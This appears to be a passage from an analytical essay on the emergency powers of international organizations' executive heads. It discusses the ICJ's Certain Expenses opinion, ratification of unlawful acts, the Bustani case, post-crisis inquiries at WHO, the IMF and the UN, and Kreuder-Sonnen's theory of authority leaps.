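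Hammarskjöld had much more discretion in the Congo. The Council resolution that followed his use of Article 99 in July 1960 authorized him "to take the necessary steps" to provide military assistance. It did not specify the size of the force, name the countries that would supply it or set a date for its withdrawal. Hammarskjöld chose the countries himself, and within four days about 3,500 soldiers had arrived. In September, when the Congo's president and prime minister each claimed to have dismissed the other, UN officials closed the airports and the capital's radio station. They wanted to prevent violence, but the closures hurt the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, far more than his rival. The Soviet Union, which had voted for the operation, accused Hammarskjöld of taking sides.

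The Assembly charged members $48.5 million for the rest of 1960 and another $100 million for the first ten months of 1961. The Soviet Union argued that only the Council could create such forces, and many delegations thought that the states whose conduct had made the forces necessary should pay for them. France objected that the Assembly was overriding national parliaments. Some poorer members said they could not afford their shares. Winiarski (1962), the Court's president, reported in *Dissenting Opinion of President Winiarski* that 35 members had paid for the 1960 costs of the Congo operation by the end of 1961 and 64 had not. For the 1961 costs, 21 had paid and 78 had not.

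France proposed an amendment to ask the Court first whether the Assembly had approved the spending in conformity with the UN Charter. The Assembly rejected it and asked only whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 requires members to bear in the shares the Assembly sets. The Court decided that it could still consider the rest of the Charter.

### How the Court reached its answer

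The Court began with the wording of Article 17, which refers to "the budget" and "the expenses" without limiting either to salaries and buildings. Practice supported a broad reading, because every year since 1947 the Assembly had provided for unforeseen costs of peace and security.

Opponents replied that the Charter reserves action to maintain peace to the Security Council. The Court answered that the Council's responsibility is "primary" but not exclusive. The Charter requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question that needs "action", but the Court took this to mean coercive action against a state. Egypt had agreed to the force sent there, and the Congolese government had asked for the force in the Congo, which had no authority to fight any state.

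The Court then set out its test for ultra vires acts. Spending that serves none of the UN's purposes cannot be an expense of the organization. But if an act can reasonably be described as appropriate for one of those purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires the Organization". An objector therefore has to show that the act was unlawful. Since the UN's purposes include international peace, this is very hard for almost any peacekeeping operation.

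If the organization had the power to act but the wrong organ used it, the Court considered the act irregular under the organization's internal structure. That irregularity does not necessarily release the organization from its debts. Legal systems often hold a body to commitments its agent made to outsiders, even without authority. The Court added that the UN has no procedure for testing whether its acts are valid. The Charter's drafters had rejected proposals to give the Court the final say, so each organ must decide on its own powers, "in the first place at least". If the Secretary-General takes on obligations under a mandate from the Council or the Assembly, the Assembly "has no alternative but to honour these engagements".

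Suppose the executive head in the invented canal case hires a contractor for $3 million to brace the lock gate, although the rules reserve such contracts for the board. On the Court's reasoning, the organization would probably have to pay the contractor, who could not have known about the rule. The members could discipline the executive head, but they would still have to share the $3 million. The presumption would not have helped her if she had spent the money on something unrelated to the organization's purposes.

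### Approval of Hammarskjöld's choices

A further objection concerned Hammarskjöld personally. Under the Charter, opponents argued, the Council decides which states carry out its decisions on peace, but in the Congo he had picked them. The Court answered with a list of what the Council and the Assembly had done next:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 July 1960 | Hammarskjöld told the Council which states he had asked for troops or equipment and which had agreed |
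| 22 July | The Council unanimously commended his prompt action and his report |
| 9 August | The Council confirmed the authority it had given him |
| 20 September | The Assembly fully supported the Council's resolutions |
| 21 February and 24 November 1961 | The Council reaffirmed its earlier resolutions |

The Court called the August resolution an "emphatic ratification". Given such repeated approval, it could not conclude that the operation had usurped the Council's powers.

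This reasoning combines two ideas. The later votes may show what the Council had meant in July, in which case Hammarskjöld had authority all along, or they may have supplied authority that he had lacked. The Court didn't need to choose, because the result was the same. Only the second idea would help an executive head who had plainly exceeded her mandate.

The argument is strongest for the choice of troops. The Council knew whom Hammarskjöld had asked, and the Soviet Union voted for the July and August resolutions that followed his choice. The argument is weaker for the closing of the airports and the radio station, because the July and August votes came too early to approve the closures, and the later resolutions endorsed the general policy without mentioning them.

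### The judges who disagreed

The Court answered yes by nine votes to five. Winiarski, in dissent, denied that a good purpose makes an act lawful. He thought the drafters had chosen to give up some useful action rather than upset the balance between the organs. He also pointed out that both operations rested on recommendations, which bind only the states that accept them, and he did not see how a recommendation could oblige other states to pay. The majority held that the Assembly's budget decisions do bind members. That is a fair reading of Article 17, but it lets the Assembly charge states for operations it could not have ordered them to join.

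The Soviet judge disputed the evidence of ratification. Koretsky (1962), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Koretsky*, argued that the Congo operation had exceeded both Hammarskjöld's mandates and the Charter, and that the Court was wrong to treat the absence of votes against as approval. In 1956 the Soviet delegation had called the force in Egypt contrary to the Charter but abstained because Egypt had agreed to the troops. More than 30 states that had abstained on paying for the Congo operation later paid nothing, which he called "a peculiar voting by non-payment". His point about abstentions is reasonable, but it does not apply to the resolutions of July and August 1960, which the Soviet Union supported.

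A third dissenter, Bustamante (1962), came closer to the majority. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bustamante*, he accepted that the UN's acts are presumed lawful and thought the Council's later resolutions on the Congo had ratified the earlier ones. But he insisted that a member may challenge an act, and that the UN should rule on the objections before anyone could say whether the costs were lawful expenses. In the meantime, he thought, outsiders who had dealt with the UN should keep their rights.

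Even some judges in the majority wanted limits. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, Fitzmaurice (1962) warned that if a vote to spend money made the spending valid, the Assembly could do almost anything. He thought members therefore needed a last-resort right to refuse payment, though an unlimited right would give the biggest contributors a veto. He also doubted that the Court's point about action by the wrong organ should extend very far. It protects a supplier who is owed money, but the division of powers ought to count in an internal dispute among members over their shares. That seems right, because otherwise an executive head could get around the board by signing a contract before it meets.

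### The members who still would not pay

The Assembly accepted the opinion in December 1962, although it was only advisory. According to the United Nations record, one delegate told the Assembly's budget committee that the opinion lacked the authority its supporters had expected, because the Court's president had dissented and four of the nine judges in the majority had stated reservations. The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay.

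Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes at least two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed more than that, and the United States wanted to enforce the rule. Most members feared that enforcing it would break up the organization. When the Assembly opened on 1 December 1964, they agreed to make decisions only without a vote. They settled the elections to the Security Council by privately telling the Assembly's president their preferences. Albania forced one vote in February 1965, which the other members treated as procedural.

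In August 1965 the United States dropped its demand and said that it, too, might refuse to pay for an operation if it ever had strong reasons. The Soviet Union had lost the legal argument but kept its vote without paying. The opinion had more effect in the long run. Since 1973 the Assembly has charged the cost of most new peacekeeping forces to all members, on a separate scale under which the permanent members of the Council pay more. Several delegations had proposed something similar before the case went to the Court.

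### Implied powers and their limits

The 1962 presumption built on the Court's 1949 *Reparation* opinion. Extremists had killed a UN mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem, and the Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from the state responsible. The Charter has no provision for this, but the Court held that the UN has the powers essential to its duties even if the Charter does not mention them. Judge Green Hackworth objected that an organization should have only the implied powers it needs in order to use its express ones.

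The 1962 test is easier to meet than the 1949 test. The Court will imply a power only if it is essential, but it will presume an act valid if the act looks appropriate for one of the organization's purposes. An executive head defending an emergency act would therefore do better to rely on the presumption.

The presumption can fail, however. In 1960, two years before *Certain Expenses*, the Court held that the assembly of the UN's maritime organization, now called the IMO, had not formed its safety committee in accordance with the organization's treaty. The treaty required at least eight of the committee's fourteen members to come from the largest ship-owning nations. The assembly had left out Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, because foreigners owned many of the ships that flew their flags. In 1961 the assembly dissolved the committee, elected another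 and confirmed the measures the old one had taken.

In 1996 the Court considered an organization's own powers, after WHO asked whether a state's use of nuclear weapons would be lawful, given the effects on health. The Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. It reasoned that WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but that its work would be the same whether or not their use was legal, and that other UN bodies deal with the law of weapons. WHO's assembly had adopted the request by a proper majority, but the Court held that correct voting alone cannot repair a fundamental defect such as acting ultra vires.

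The objectors relied on an exact rule about membership in 1960 and on a division of work among organizations in 1996, both of which were more specific than a broad purpose. Founders who want enforceable limits on emergency powers should therefore write specific prohibitions, because a general statement of purposes restrains very little.

### Objecting without a court

These opinions are rare because the Court can give one only if an authorized organ asks. A majority that has just approved an act has little reason to request one, and a single state cannot. The European Union is an exception, since its courts reviewed Draghi's bond-buying programme. Elsewhere, a member that considers an act unlawful has to find another way to object.

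A member that objects to an act can withhold its dues. Winiarski defended this as sometimes the only protest open to a loyal member, because no tribunal can declare the act void. But its effect depends on the member's wealth. The United States is assessed for 22% of the UN's regular budget and the poorest members for 0.001% each, so hardly anyone would notice if one of the poorest refused to pay.

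A member can also leave. The United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization in 1977, complaining of politicized decisions and neglect of due process, and returned in 1980. Withdrawal puts pressure on an organization, but it removes the objecting member's vote and does not settle whether the disputed act was lawful.

Immunity usually prevents national courts from hearing claims against international organizations. A Belgian who sued the UN in Brussels over damage by its troops in the Congo lost on that ground in 1966. The UN had already negotiated a settlement with Belgium, agreeing to pay $1.5 million for the claims of Belgian nationals.

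Staff tribunals are the main courts that regularly set aside an international organization's decisions. They hear complaints from employees about their jobs, including one from an executive head.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its members renewed his appointment by acclamation in May 2000, a year before his first term ended. In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for his resignation. The motion failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all the Council's members, and only 17 voted for it, with 5 against and 18 abstaining. The United States then obtained a special session of all the member states, which dismissed him on 22 April with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of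 the states taking part voted to remove him.

The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy and damage to staff morale. He replied that the members had given in to an American threat to withhold contributions. His supporters believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty while Washington was preparing for war.

Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which handles staff cases for many organizations. The OPCW argued that a staff tribunal could not review a political decision by the organization's highest body. The tribunal ruled against the OPCW in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. The judges held that ending an international civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the highest body makes it for political reasons. They reasoned that letting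 members dismiss a head at will would expose the whole staff to political pressure. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a fair procedure before an independent and impartial body.

The tribunal set aside Bustani's dismissal and awarded him his salary to the end of his term in May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give to an OPCW aid programme. He did not ask for his job back, and the OPCW had already replaced him.

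The ruling gives an executive head some protection after an unpopular emergency decision. Members can reverse the decision at once, but if the organization accepts this tribunal's jurisdiction, they cannot lawfully dismiss the head just because they have lost confidence in him or her. Overriding this protection is fairly cheap, however, and a government that badly wanted Bustani gone might consider his removal worth three years of one salary.

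The judgment also treats a political office much like any other job. The *Casenote* on the case points out that the chief officer of an international organization is more than an employee. A parliament can usually remove a prime minister without proving misconduct, and member states have an even better reason to want that option if their executive head can act in a crisis without asking them. The OPCW's treaty had no rule on removal. Founders could reduce the conflict by writing the grounds for removal, the majority required and a right to be heard into the treaty and the head's contract before appointing anyone.

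### What ratification can cure

Whether a later vote can repair an unlawful act depends on what was wrong with it.

| What was wrong | What a later vote can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The executive head lacked authority, but the governing body had it | The governing body can approve the act | Hammarskjöld's choice of troops, if his mandate did not already cover it |
| The wrong organ acted | The right organ can adopt the act as its own | The maritime committee's measures, confirmed in 1961 |
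| The organization had no such power | No organ can supply it | WHO's question about nuclear weapons |
| The act violated an individual's rights | Approval does not remove the claim | Bustani's dismissal |

As the third row shows, an organ cannot ratify an act that the organization itself had no power to do, because the organ would be giving away a power that it never received. But the members can amend the treaty, or individual states can agree to support the act. Fitzmaurice thought that members need not pay for activities outside the Charter unless they specifically consent in that case.

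However, this category is small because no court can annul a UN act, as *Separate Opinion of Judge Morelli* (Morelli, 1962) explains. In national law, most defective official acts are voidable, meaning they count as valid until a court annuls them, and challengers usually face a deadline. Without such a court, a UN act must be either fully valid or void from the start. If every breach of the rules made an act void, nobody could rely on anything the UN did. Morelli therefore reserved invalidity for extreme cases, such as a resolution that failed to get the required majority or had nothing to do with the UN's purposes.

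This is sensible for people who deal with an organization, but it means that most breaches of the rules have no legal consequence. It also works poorly for irreversible acts, because members may not agree that an act was void until it is too late to reverse its effects.

Suppose the head of the canal organization seizes the fruit on the waiting ships and gives it to a nearby town. The treaty gives the organization no power over cargo, but the board approves the seizure by nine votes to three. The nine can agree to pay for the fruit, but they cannot make the other three share the cost as an ordinary expense. Even if all twelve had agreed, the owners of the fruit would still have a claim. If the head had only kept the lock closed for longer than her instructions allowed, a simple majority could have validly approved it afterwards, provided the board itself had the power to close the lock.

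Members also need to know what they are approving. The Council's vote of 22 July 1960 clearly covered Hammarskjöld's choice of troops because his report had listed the countries. A resolution that merely thanks an executive head for her leadership leaves room for dispute over whether it covered an act she had not disclosed.

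## Independent inquiries after the crisis

When members vote on an emergency act within days of it, they know little beyond what the executive head has told them. An independent inquiry starts later and has time to read the files and question the people involved. It can establish what happened and recommend changes, but unlike a ratification vote, it does not decide whether the act remains valid.

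Members can approve an act that an inquiry later criticizes. In May 2010 the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) approved a loan of about €30 billion to Greece. Six years later the IMF's own evaluators criticized how the Board had reached that decision. The programme had ended four years before their criticism, after Greece had drawn two-thirds of the money.

### Six inquiries

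WHO's governing bodies asked for outside reviews after three emergencies. Harvey Fineberg chaired the committee on the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, which reported in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). Barbara Stocking, a former chief executive of Oxfam GB, led the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which examined the response to the West African epidemic. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who had led the governments of New Zealand and Liberia, led the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which published its conclusions in *COVID-19* (2021).

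The other three inquiries came from inside the organizations. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016) covers the Fund's loans during the euro crisis. Amano issued the IAEA's report on Fukushima in 2015. Charles Petrie, a former UN official, led a review of the UN's conduct in the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009, when as many as 40,000 civilians died.

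| Inquiry | Who appointed it | Access to papers and people | Finding on timing | What became of its proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1, 2011 | WHO's Director-General, with the Board's approval | Full access to internal papers; hearings open to the press | WHO did not rush its highest alert | The Assembly urged members to support all 15, but a proposed emergency fund took four years |
| Ebola, 2015 | WHO's Director-General, at the Board's request | Full access to internal papers; visits to the three worst-hit countries | WHO declared the emergency far too late | WHO created a fund and a single emergencies programme; members rejected an earlier level of alert |
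| COVID-19, 2021 | WHO's Director-General named two co-chairs, who chose the rest | Interviews, and papers that WHO supplied on request | WHO could probably have declared the emergency eight days sooner | Members amended the health regulations in 2024, but did not limit the Director-General to one term |
| Fukushima, 2015 | The IAEA's Director General, who issued the report himself | About 180 experts from 42 countries | No verdict on the Director General | Members had already adopted an action plan in 2011 |
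| Euro crisis, 2016 | A permanent office, independent of the IMF's management | Late and incomplete | The IMF came in after European governments had ruled out debt relief | The Board gave full or qualified support to all five |
| Sri Lanka, 2012 | The UN Secretary-General | Internal UN papers and staff | The UN as a whole failed to speak out | The Secretary-General launched a human rights initiative in 2013 |

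### Too early, too late, eight days late

Critics of WHO's handling of H1N1 claimed that it had rushed to declare its highest influenza alert to trigger vaccine contracts. The Fineberg committee found "no evidence of malfeasance" and concluded that WHO had held the alert back until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, said the draft report cleared WHO of having declared "a fake pandemic" to enrich industry, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2011).

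The Stocking panel reached the opposite kind of verdict on Chan's next large emergency, the Ebola outbreak that began in 2013. WHO called the outbreak unprecedented at a press conference in April 2014, but no international mobilization followed. Experienced WHO staff and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the outbreak was serious. Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, almost five months after it had taken hold. By mid-September there were more than 7,000 cases, and by the following May more than 11,000 people had died, according to Medical Xpress (2015).

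The panel found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration, and said that independent and courageous decision-making had been absent. It listed many causes, including unreliable case reports and some national authorities' early denials of the extent of the outbreak. WHO's leaders worried about the affected countries' trade and about challenging their governments, remembered the criticism over H1N1, and seem to have hoped that good diplomacy would be enough.

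The panel could not determine whether the staff's warnings failed to reach senior leaders or reached them but did not strike them as significant. WHO needed a better reporting line if the warnings got stuck on the way up, but better judgement at the top if Chan's team read them and did nothing. The panel had full access to internal papers, but it met only three times and finished in about four months.

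Clark and Sirleaf's panel on COVID-19 thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before Director-General Tedros declared one. The panel gave this delay little weight. *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe* quotes Clark as saying that even with an earlier alarm, "we might still have ended up in the same place". The panel was more critical of what governments did after the declaration, and called February 2020 "a lost month". An inquiry limited to the executive head's conduct would have missed the governments' part in the failure.

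The other inquiries focused less on the head of the organization. The IMF's evaluators examined how the Fund had made its decisions and stated that judging their merits was not their purpose. The loan to Greece was more than five times the normal limit, and the rules allowed a loan of that size only if the country's debt was sustainable with high probability. The staff could not say that it was, so the Board changed the rule in the same decision that approved the loan. The policy also required the Fund to involve the Board early, and the evaluators found that it had done so only "in a perfunctory manner". Senior staff were almost evenly split over the loan, and the Managing Director went along with what European governments had already decided.

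The New York Times' *Leaked Report on Sri Lanka Critical of U.N* (2012) reported that a draft of Petrie's review called the UN's response in Sri Lanka "a grave failure of the U.N." The draft also criticized a deep-rooted reluctance among staff there to stand up for the people they were supposed to help. In the foreword to the Fukushima report, Amano blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable", but he did not judge how quickly he himself had spoken out.

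### The head chooses the investigators

In five of the six cases, the executive head appointed the inquiry or its leaders. The evidence that heads choose friendly people is fairly weak. Chan's appointees wrote the harshest of the three WHO reports, and Ban Ki-moon's appointee wrote the critical report on Sri Lanka. A panel of well-known outsiders also has its own reputation to protect, which gives it a reason not to favor the head.

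Control over whether and when an inquiry starts may matter more. A group of experts advised Ban in April 2011 to have the UN's conduct in Sri Lanka reviewed. According to Inner City Press, Petrie's panel began work in late April 2012, a year later and almost three years after the war ended. During such a delay, memories fade and staff move to other jobs.

WHO's members tried to make the COVID-19 inquiry more independent. Under the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Terms of Reference* (2020), the Director-General named only the two co-chairs. They chose the other eleven members, and the panel had its own secretariat and reported directly to the governing bodies. This is a clear improvement on the Stocking panel, which drew on support from WHO's own evaluation office.

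Some conflicts of interest remained on the panel. One member, Precious Matsoso, had chaired the committee that oversees WHO's emergency work. Another, Zhong Nanshan, was the doctor who had announced on Chinese television on 20 January 2020 that the virus was passing between people. Both knew a great deal about the subject, but the panel was judging events in which they had taken part. The Fineberg committee had a more direct conflict, because one of its original members, John Mackenzie, had chaired the group of experts that advised Chan during the pandemic. He had to resign, and the committee heard him as a witness.

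### Papers in personal files

The IMF's evaluators were the most independent of the six groups and had the most trouble getting documents. Staff had prepared many documents outside the regular channels and sometimes kept them in personal files. The evaluators found no written records on some sensitive matters and could not determine who had made some decisions. They received other documents only after the Managing Director intervened, when a draft of their report was already circulating.

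A right of access to documents is therefore of little use if nobody filed them. This can happen without bad faith, because people in a crisis use whatever is quickest, and a note that might frighten the markets is less likely to leak if it is kept off a shared server. But the decisions that staff most carefully keep out of the files are likely to be the ones an inquiry most needs to examine.

The evaluators also had to argue that they could study the 2010 loan to Greece. Their rules forbade interference with current programmes, and several Executive Directors and senior officials said this ruled out the loan because a later one that continued it was still running. The office went ahead anyway, unsure how much cooperation it would get. If an inquiry has to wait until an emergency ends, an executive head who decides when it ends can also postpone the inquiry.

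WHO kept the names of its H1N1 advisers confidential for more than a year to protect them from outside pressure. Five members of the advisory committee and one adviser outside it had declared possible conflicts of interest, which WHO judged too minor to exclude them. The Fineberg committee accepted WHO's reason for confidentiality but found that the secrecy had added to suspicion. It held its own hearings in front of governments and journalists, and published its draft conclusions for comment. Its members signed non-disclosure agreements only for access to confidential legal documents, which seems a reasonable exception.

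### What people knew at the time

The Fineberg committee held that fair criticism of a decision can rest only on what people knew when they made it. H1N1 turned out to be mild for most patients, but the early figures were alarming. In a study of 899 people in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. In August 2009, scientific advisers to the US president said that 30,000 to 90,000 deaths were possible in the United States. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of actual deaths.

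The finding on COVID-19 mostly passes this test. By 22 January 2020, Thailand and Japan had confirmed cases, and Chinese experts had said publicly that the virus was spreading between people. But WHO's expert committee had the same facts that week and split evenly. A panel that knows how the pandemic developed will find the criteria easier to apply than those experts did. The finding is therefore a better argument for changing the rules than for blaming Tedros, and the panel largely used it that way, describing the health regulations as a conservative instrument that held back rapid action.

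The committee's rule suits an inquiry into whether a person acted reasonably, but would be too narrow for an inquiry into what should change. If an alarm proved unnecessary, members want to know which estimate was wrong, even if everyone had good reason to believe it. An inquiry can cover both questions if its report treats them in separate chapters.

### Recommendations that nobody has to carry out

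The Health Assembly urged members to support the Fineberg committee's 15 recommendations, but a government that ignored them faced no penalty. The first recommendation was to speed up work on the basic capacities that every state needed by 2012 to detect and report outbreaks. Of 128 states that answered a questionnaire, only about one in ten had them all in place. By November 2014, 64 states said they had finished, 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not reported. Stocking's panel believed that the world would have been far better prepared for Ebola if members had carried out the 2011 proposals.

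The Fineberg committee also recommended an emergency fund of at least $100 million, but members created one only after the West African Ebola epidemic. The recommendation counts as carried out, although the fund was nearly empty by 2026.

Stocking's panel made 21 recommendations and acknowledged that they were addressed to many different actors and depended on one another. One was to create an intermediate level of alert below a full emergency. WHO passed the idea to another committee, governments discussed it, and in 2024, nine years after the panel proposed it, the members rejected a version of it. They were entitled to reject it, but they should have decided sooner.

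The same panel wanted an independent board to oversee WHO's emergency work. WHO now has a standing oversight committee that advises the Director-General and reports to the Assembly. The COVID-19 panel proposed limiting the Director-General to a single seven-year term, so that they would not depend on governments for re-election. Members re-elected Tedros a year later. The COVID-19 panel says it guided many later reforms, which is probably true of some, but this is its own assessment of its influence.

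The UN first responded to the Sri Lanka review by having a group of senior advisers study its recommendations, according to UN News' *UN will use internal review of activities in Sri Lanka*. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2012) called for concrete measures instead. In 2013 Ban launched the Human Rights up Front initiative. In 2019 another inquiry, by the former diplomat Gert Rosenthal, found a systemic failure in the UN's conduct in Myanmar, where its officials had again disagreed about whether to speak out.

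The IMF has a better arrangement, because its management must produce an implementation plan after an evaluation and report on progress to the Board. But the plan can be only as precise as the recommendation. The evaluators' fifth recommendation asked the Board and management to "reaffirm their commitment" to accountability and independent evaluation, which they could do with a brief statement. The Fund's staff also had to review each of these very large loans within a year of its end. They took 14 months to review the Greek loan and had not finished reviewing the Portuguese one after nearly two years.

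### Whether fear of blame makes heads act badly

Some people object to such inquiries altogether, arguing that an executive head who expects to be blamed will either wait for certainty or act on every rumour, depending on which mistake attracts more blame. The invented canal case shows how this could happen. Closing the lock was justified if the chance of a failed gate was above 2%. Suppose the head expects an inquiry to judge her by the outcome, and thinks a needless closure would hurt her a tenth as much as a collapsed gate. She will then wait until the chance of failure reaches 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If nobody ever investigates needless closures, she has no personal reason to keep the lock open whenever an inspector sounds worried.

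The Ebola panel listed the criticism over H1N1 as one of many reasons for the delay in 2014, but nobody can say how much it contributed. The accusations had also begun in the press and among politicians before the Fineberg committee reported. The committee cleared WHO, so its report should have made Chan bolder. If an organization abolished inquiries, it would still face accusations, but nobody would establish which were false.

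Evidence that blame leads to too many alarms is harder to find. WHO again waited a long time to declare an Ebola emergency in 2019, four years after the Stocking panel had criticized it for acting late.

Much of the difficulty disappears if the inquiry judges the decision instead of the outcome. The canal's head then has to show that the risk looked higher than 2% on Saturday, and she need not fear a discovery in spring that the crack was harmless. The inquiry also has to cover both needless closures and her decisions not to act, or it will examine only one kind of mistake.

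### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

By early December 2026, more than six months after the declaration of 17 May, neither WHO nor its members appear to have announced an independent inquiry into the current epidemic. The epidemic, which had reached 67 health zones in eight provinces of the DRC by mid-November, is still going on, but members have requested inquiries during epidemics before. They asked for the Stocking inquiry less than six months after the 2014 declaration, while people were still catching Ebola, and for the COVID-19 inquiry within four months of the declaration for that disease.

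WHO's standing oversight committee will presumably examine the response, but it also advises the Director-General, so it would partly be reviewing the results of its own advice.

An outside panel would ask different questions from Stocking's, because this time the most important delay came before WHO knew of the outbreak. It would need to find out who first saw unusual deaths, whom they told and how much the aid cuts had slowed the warning. Much of that evidence is in clinic registers and on the phones of local health workers, and it will soon be lost. Tedros's term ends in August 2027, and an inquiry that started after that would have to question him as a private citizen.

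### Terms of reference for a good inquiry

The members should agree on the terms before any crisis, because afterwards everyone can guess whom a given wording would hurt. The six cases suggest the following:

1. The inquiry starts automatically within 30 days of any use of an emergency power, whether or not the emergency has ended. A small episode may need only one investigator and a few pages.
2. The governing body appoints the chair, who chooses the other members. Anyone who took part in the decision or advised on it can be a witness but not a member.
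3. The inquiry has its own staff and budget, and it reports to the governing body without first clearing the text with the executive head. People it criticizes can reply in an annex.
4. It can see every paper and question any employee in private. If the secretariat refuses or cannot find something, the report lists what is missing.
5. It sets out what the head knew at each decision, and judges her conduct on that basis. Lessons that depend on later knowledge go in a separate chapter.
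6. It also examines what the members did, including warnings they ignored and information they held back.
7. It gives the members a short factual account before they vote on renewing the act, and a full report within a year.
8. Each recommendation names the person or body responsible, a date and a way to tell whether it has been done. The governing body accepts or rejects each one by a vote, and the chair returns a year later to report publicly on progress.

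The secretariat has to keep records from the first hour, long before the inquiry has a chair. An officer who does not report to the executive head should hold a copy that nobody can alter. It should include drafts, data, private messages about the decision and a note of every important call. At the canal, this would mean the inspector's photographs of the crack, the time he rang the head on Saturday and whether anyone suggested calling a second engineer. A clerk could save this in a few minutes on the day. Without it, investigators the following spring would have to rely on what each person remembered.

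## Whether powers taken in a crisis become permanent

Even if an inquiry finds that an executive head went too far, the members may let the next head do the same. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen has a theory of when this happens. He argues that in a crisis an organization can make an "authority leap", openly taking a large new power on the ground that the danger makes it necessary. Earlier research mostly described "mission creep", in which officials take on new tasks so slowly that members hardly notice. After an authority leap, the new power may become a normal part of the organization (a ratchet), or its opponents may get it limited or withdrawn (a rollback).

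### Who wins the argument afterwards

Those who gained from the new power will want to keep it, and those who lost will want to limit it. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks the outcome depends on which side persuades the other members and the public on whether the power was proportionate. The two sides argue about whether it was necessary, whether it worked and what harm it did. In his summary of the theory, *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations), he puts less weight on the speakers' skill than on circumstances that make their arguments believable. A power is easier to defend if people see the crisis as severe and lasting and the measures visibly worked, and harder to defend if the measures violated the recognized rights of individuals.

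He leaves it unclear what happens if neither side persuades anyone. According to the summary, emergency powers last only if their supporters can justify them. But according to a project description in the University of Jena's *Research Projects*, they become normal unless opponents show that they were disproportionate. The second version seems more realistic for most organizations, because they usually have to make a decision to undo a power but not to keep it.

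Kreuder-Sonnen tests the theory on two cases from each of three organizations:

| Case | New power | Who bore most of the cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, from 2001 | Anti-terrorism laws for every state | Weaker states | Ratchet |
| UN Security Council, after 2001 | Sanctions on listed terrorism suspects, with no legal remedy | The people listed | Rollback |
| WHO, SARS, 2003 | Travel warnings without the affected government's consent | China and Canada | Ratchet |
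| WHO, H1N1 influenza, 2009 | A pandemic declaration under criteria changed during the outbreak | Governments that bought vaccines | Rollback |
| European Union, from 2010 | Strict conditions on loans to euro countries | Debtor countries | Ratchet |
| European Central Bank | Support for governments' borrowing | Taxpayers, if a government defaulted | Courts upheld it, with conditions |

The clearest comparison is between the Security Council's legislation and its sanctions lists. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council ordered all states to freeze terrorists' money and criminalize support for them. Some of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that most states had not ratified. The Council legislated again in 2004, over objections from Brazil, India, Pakistan and others, and again in 2014 and 2017. In contrast, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the European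 measures enforcing the sanctions lists in 2008, and the Council gradually gave listed people more protection.

The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both the power to make laws and the power to list individuals, so Kreuder-Sonnen concludes that the wishes of powerful states cannot explain why the two powers fared differently. The new laws interfered only with the rights of states, and fear of terrorism was still strong in 2004. The lists deprived individuals of a fair hearing, and the dispute over them peaked between 2006 and 2012, when that fear had faded.

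### SARS: travel advice without a rule

SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002. It reached 32 countries and territories, infected 8,096 people and killed 774. The health regulations then in force gave WHO a formal role in only a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO could publish news of an outbreak only with the affected government's approval.

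WHO heard about SARS from unofficial sources while the Chinese authorities were denying it. In March 2003 it issued a global alert, and its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, called the disease a "worldwide health threat". In April WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and within weeks it had extended the advice to ten areas, some of them in Canada. It also publicly criticized China for withholding information, although its practice had been not to criticize members.

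Brundtland had no express authority for these measures. Some scholars defended them as consistent with the purposes of WHO's constitution, an argument similar to the reasoning in *Certain Expenses*. The Washington Post compared WHO to "the natural if unelected leader of a crowded lifeboat". The affected governments protested, but they also worked to meet WHO's criteria so that it would lift the warnings.

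SARS transmission stopped within months, and most governments considered WHO's response a success. Negotiators had been trying to revise the regulations since the mid-1990s, but could not agree on how to define unknown dangers in advance. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) describes how the secretariat then presented SARS as the model of a new kind of threat and its own conduct as the model response. In 2005 the members let WHO use unofficial reports and gave the Director-General the power to declare an emergency.

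The members legalized what Brundtland had done, but they also required the Director-General to consult an expert committee and limited how long recommendations could last. Neither rule had bound Brundtland. Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, adds that the new rules direct recommendations to governments instead of travellers. He interprets this change as a modest attempt to roll back the power used in 2003. It makes little practical difference, because travellers can still read the recommendations WHO publishes.

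### H1N1: a pandemic by definition

On 25 April 2009 Director-General Margaret Chan declared the first emergency under the new regulations, over H1N1 influenza. On 11 June she raised WHO's influenza alert to phase 6, the pandemic level. The phases came from a separate planning document written with a deadly bird flu in mind. Heath notes that the document was not designed for use with the emergency powers.

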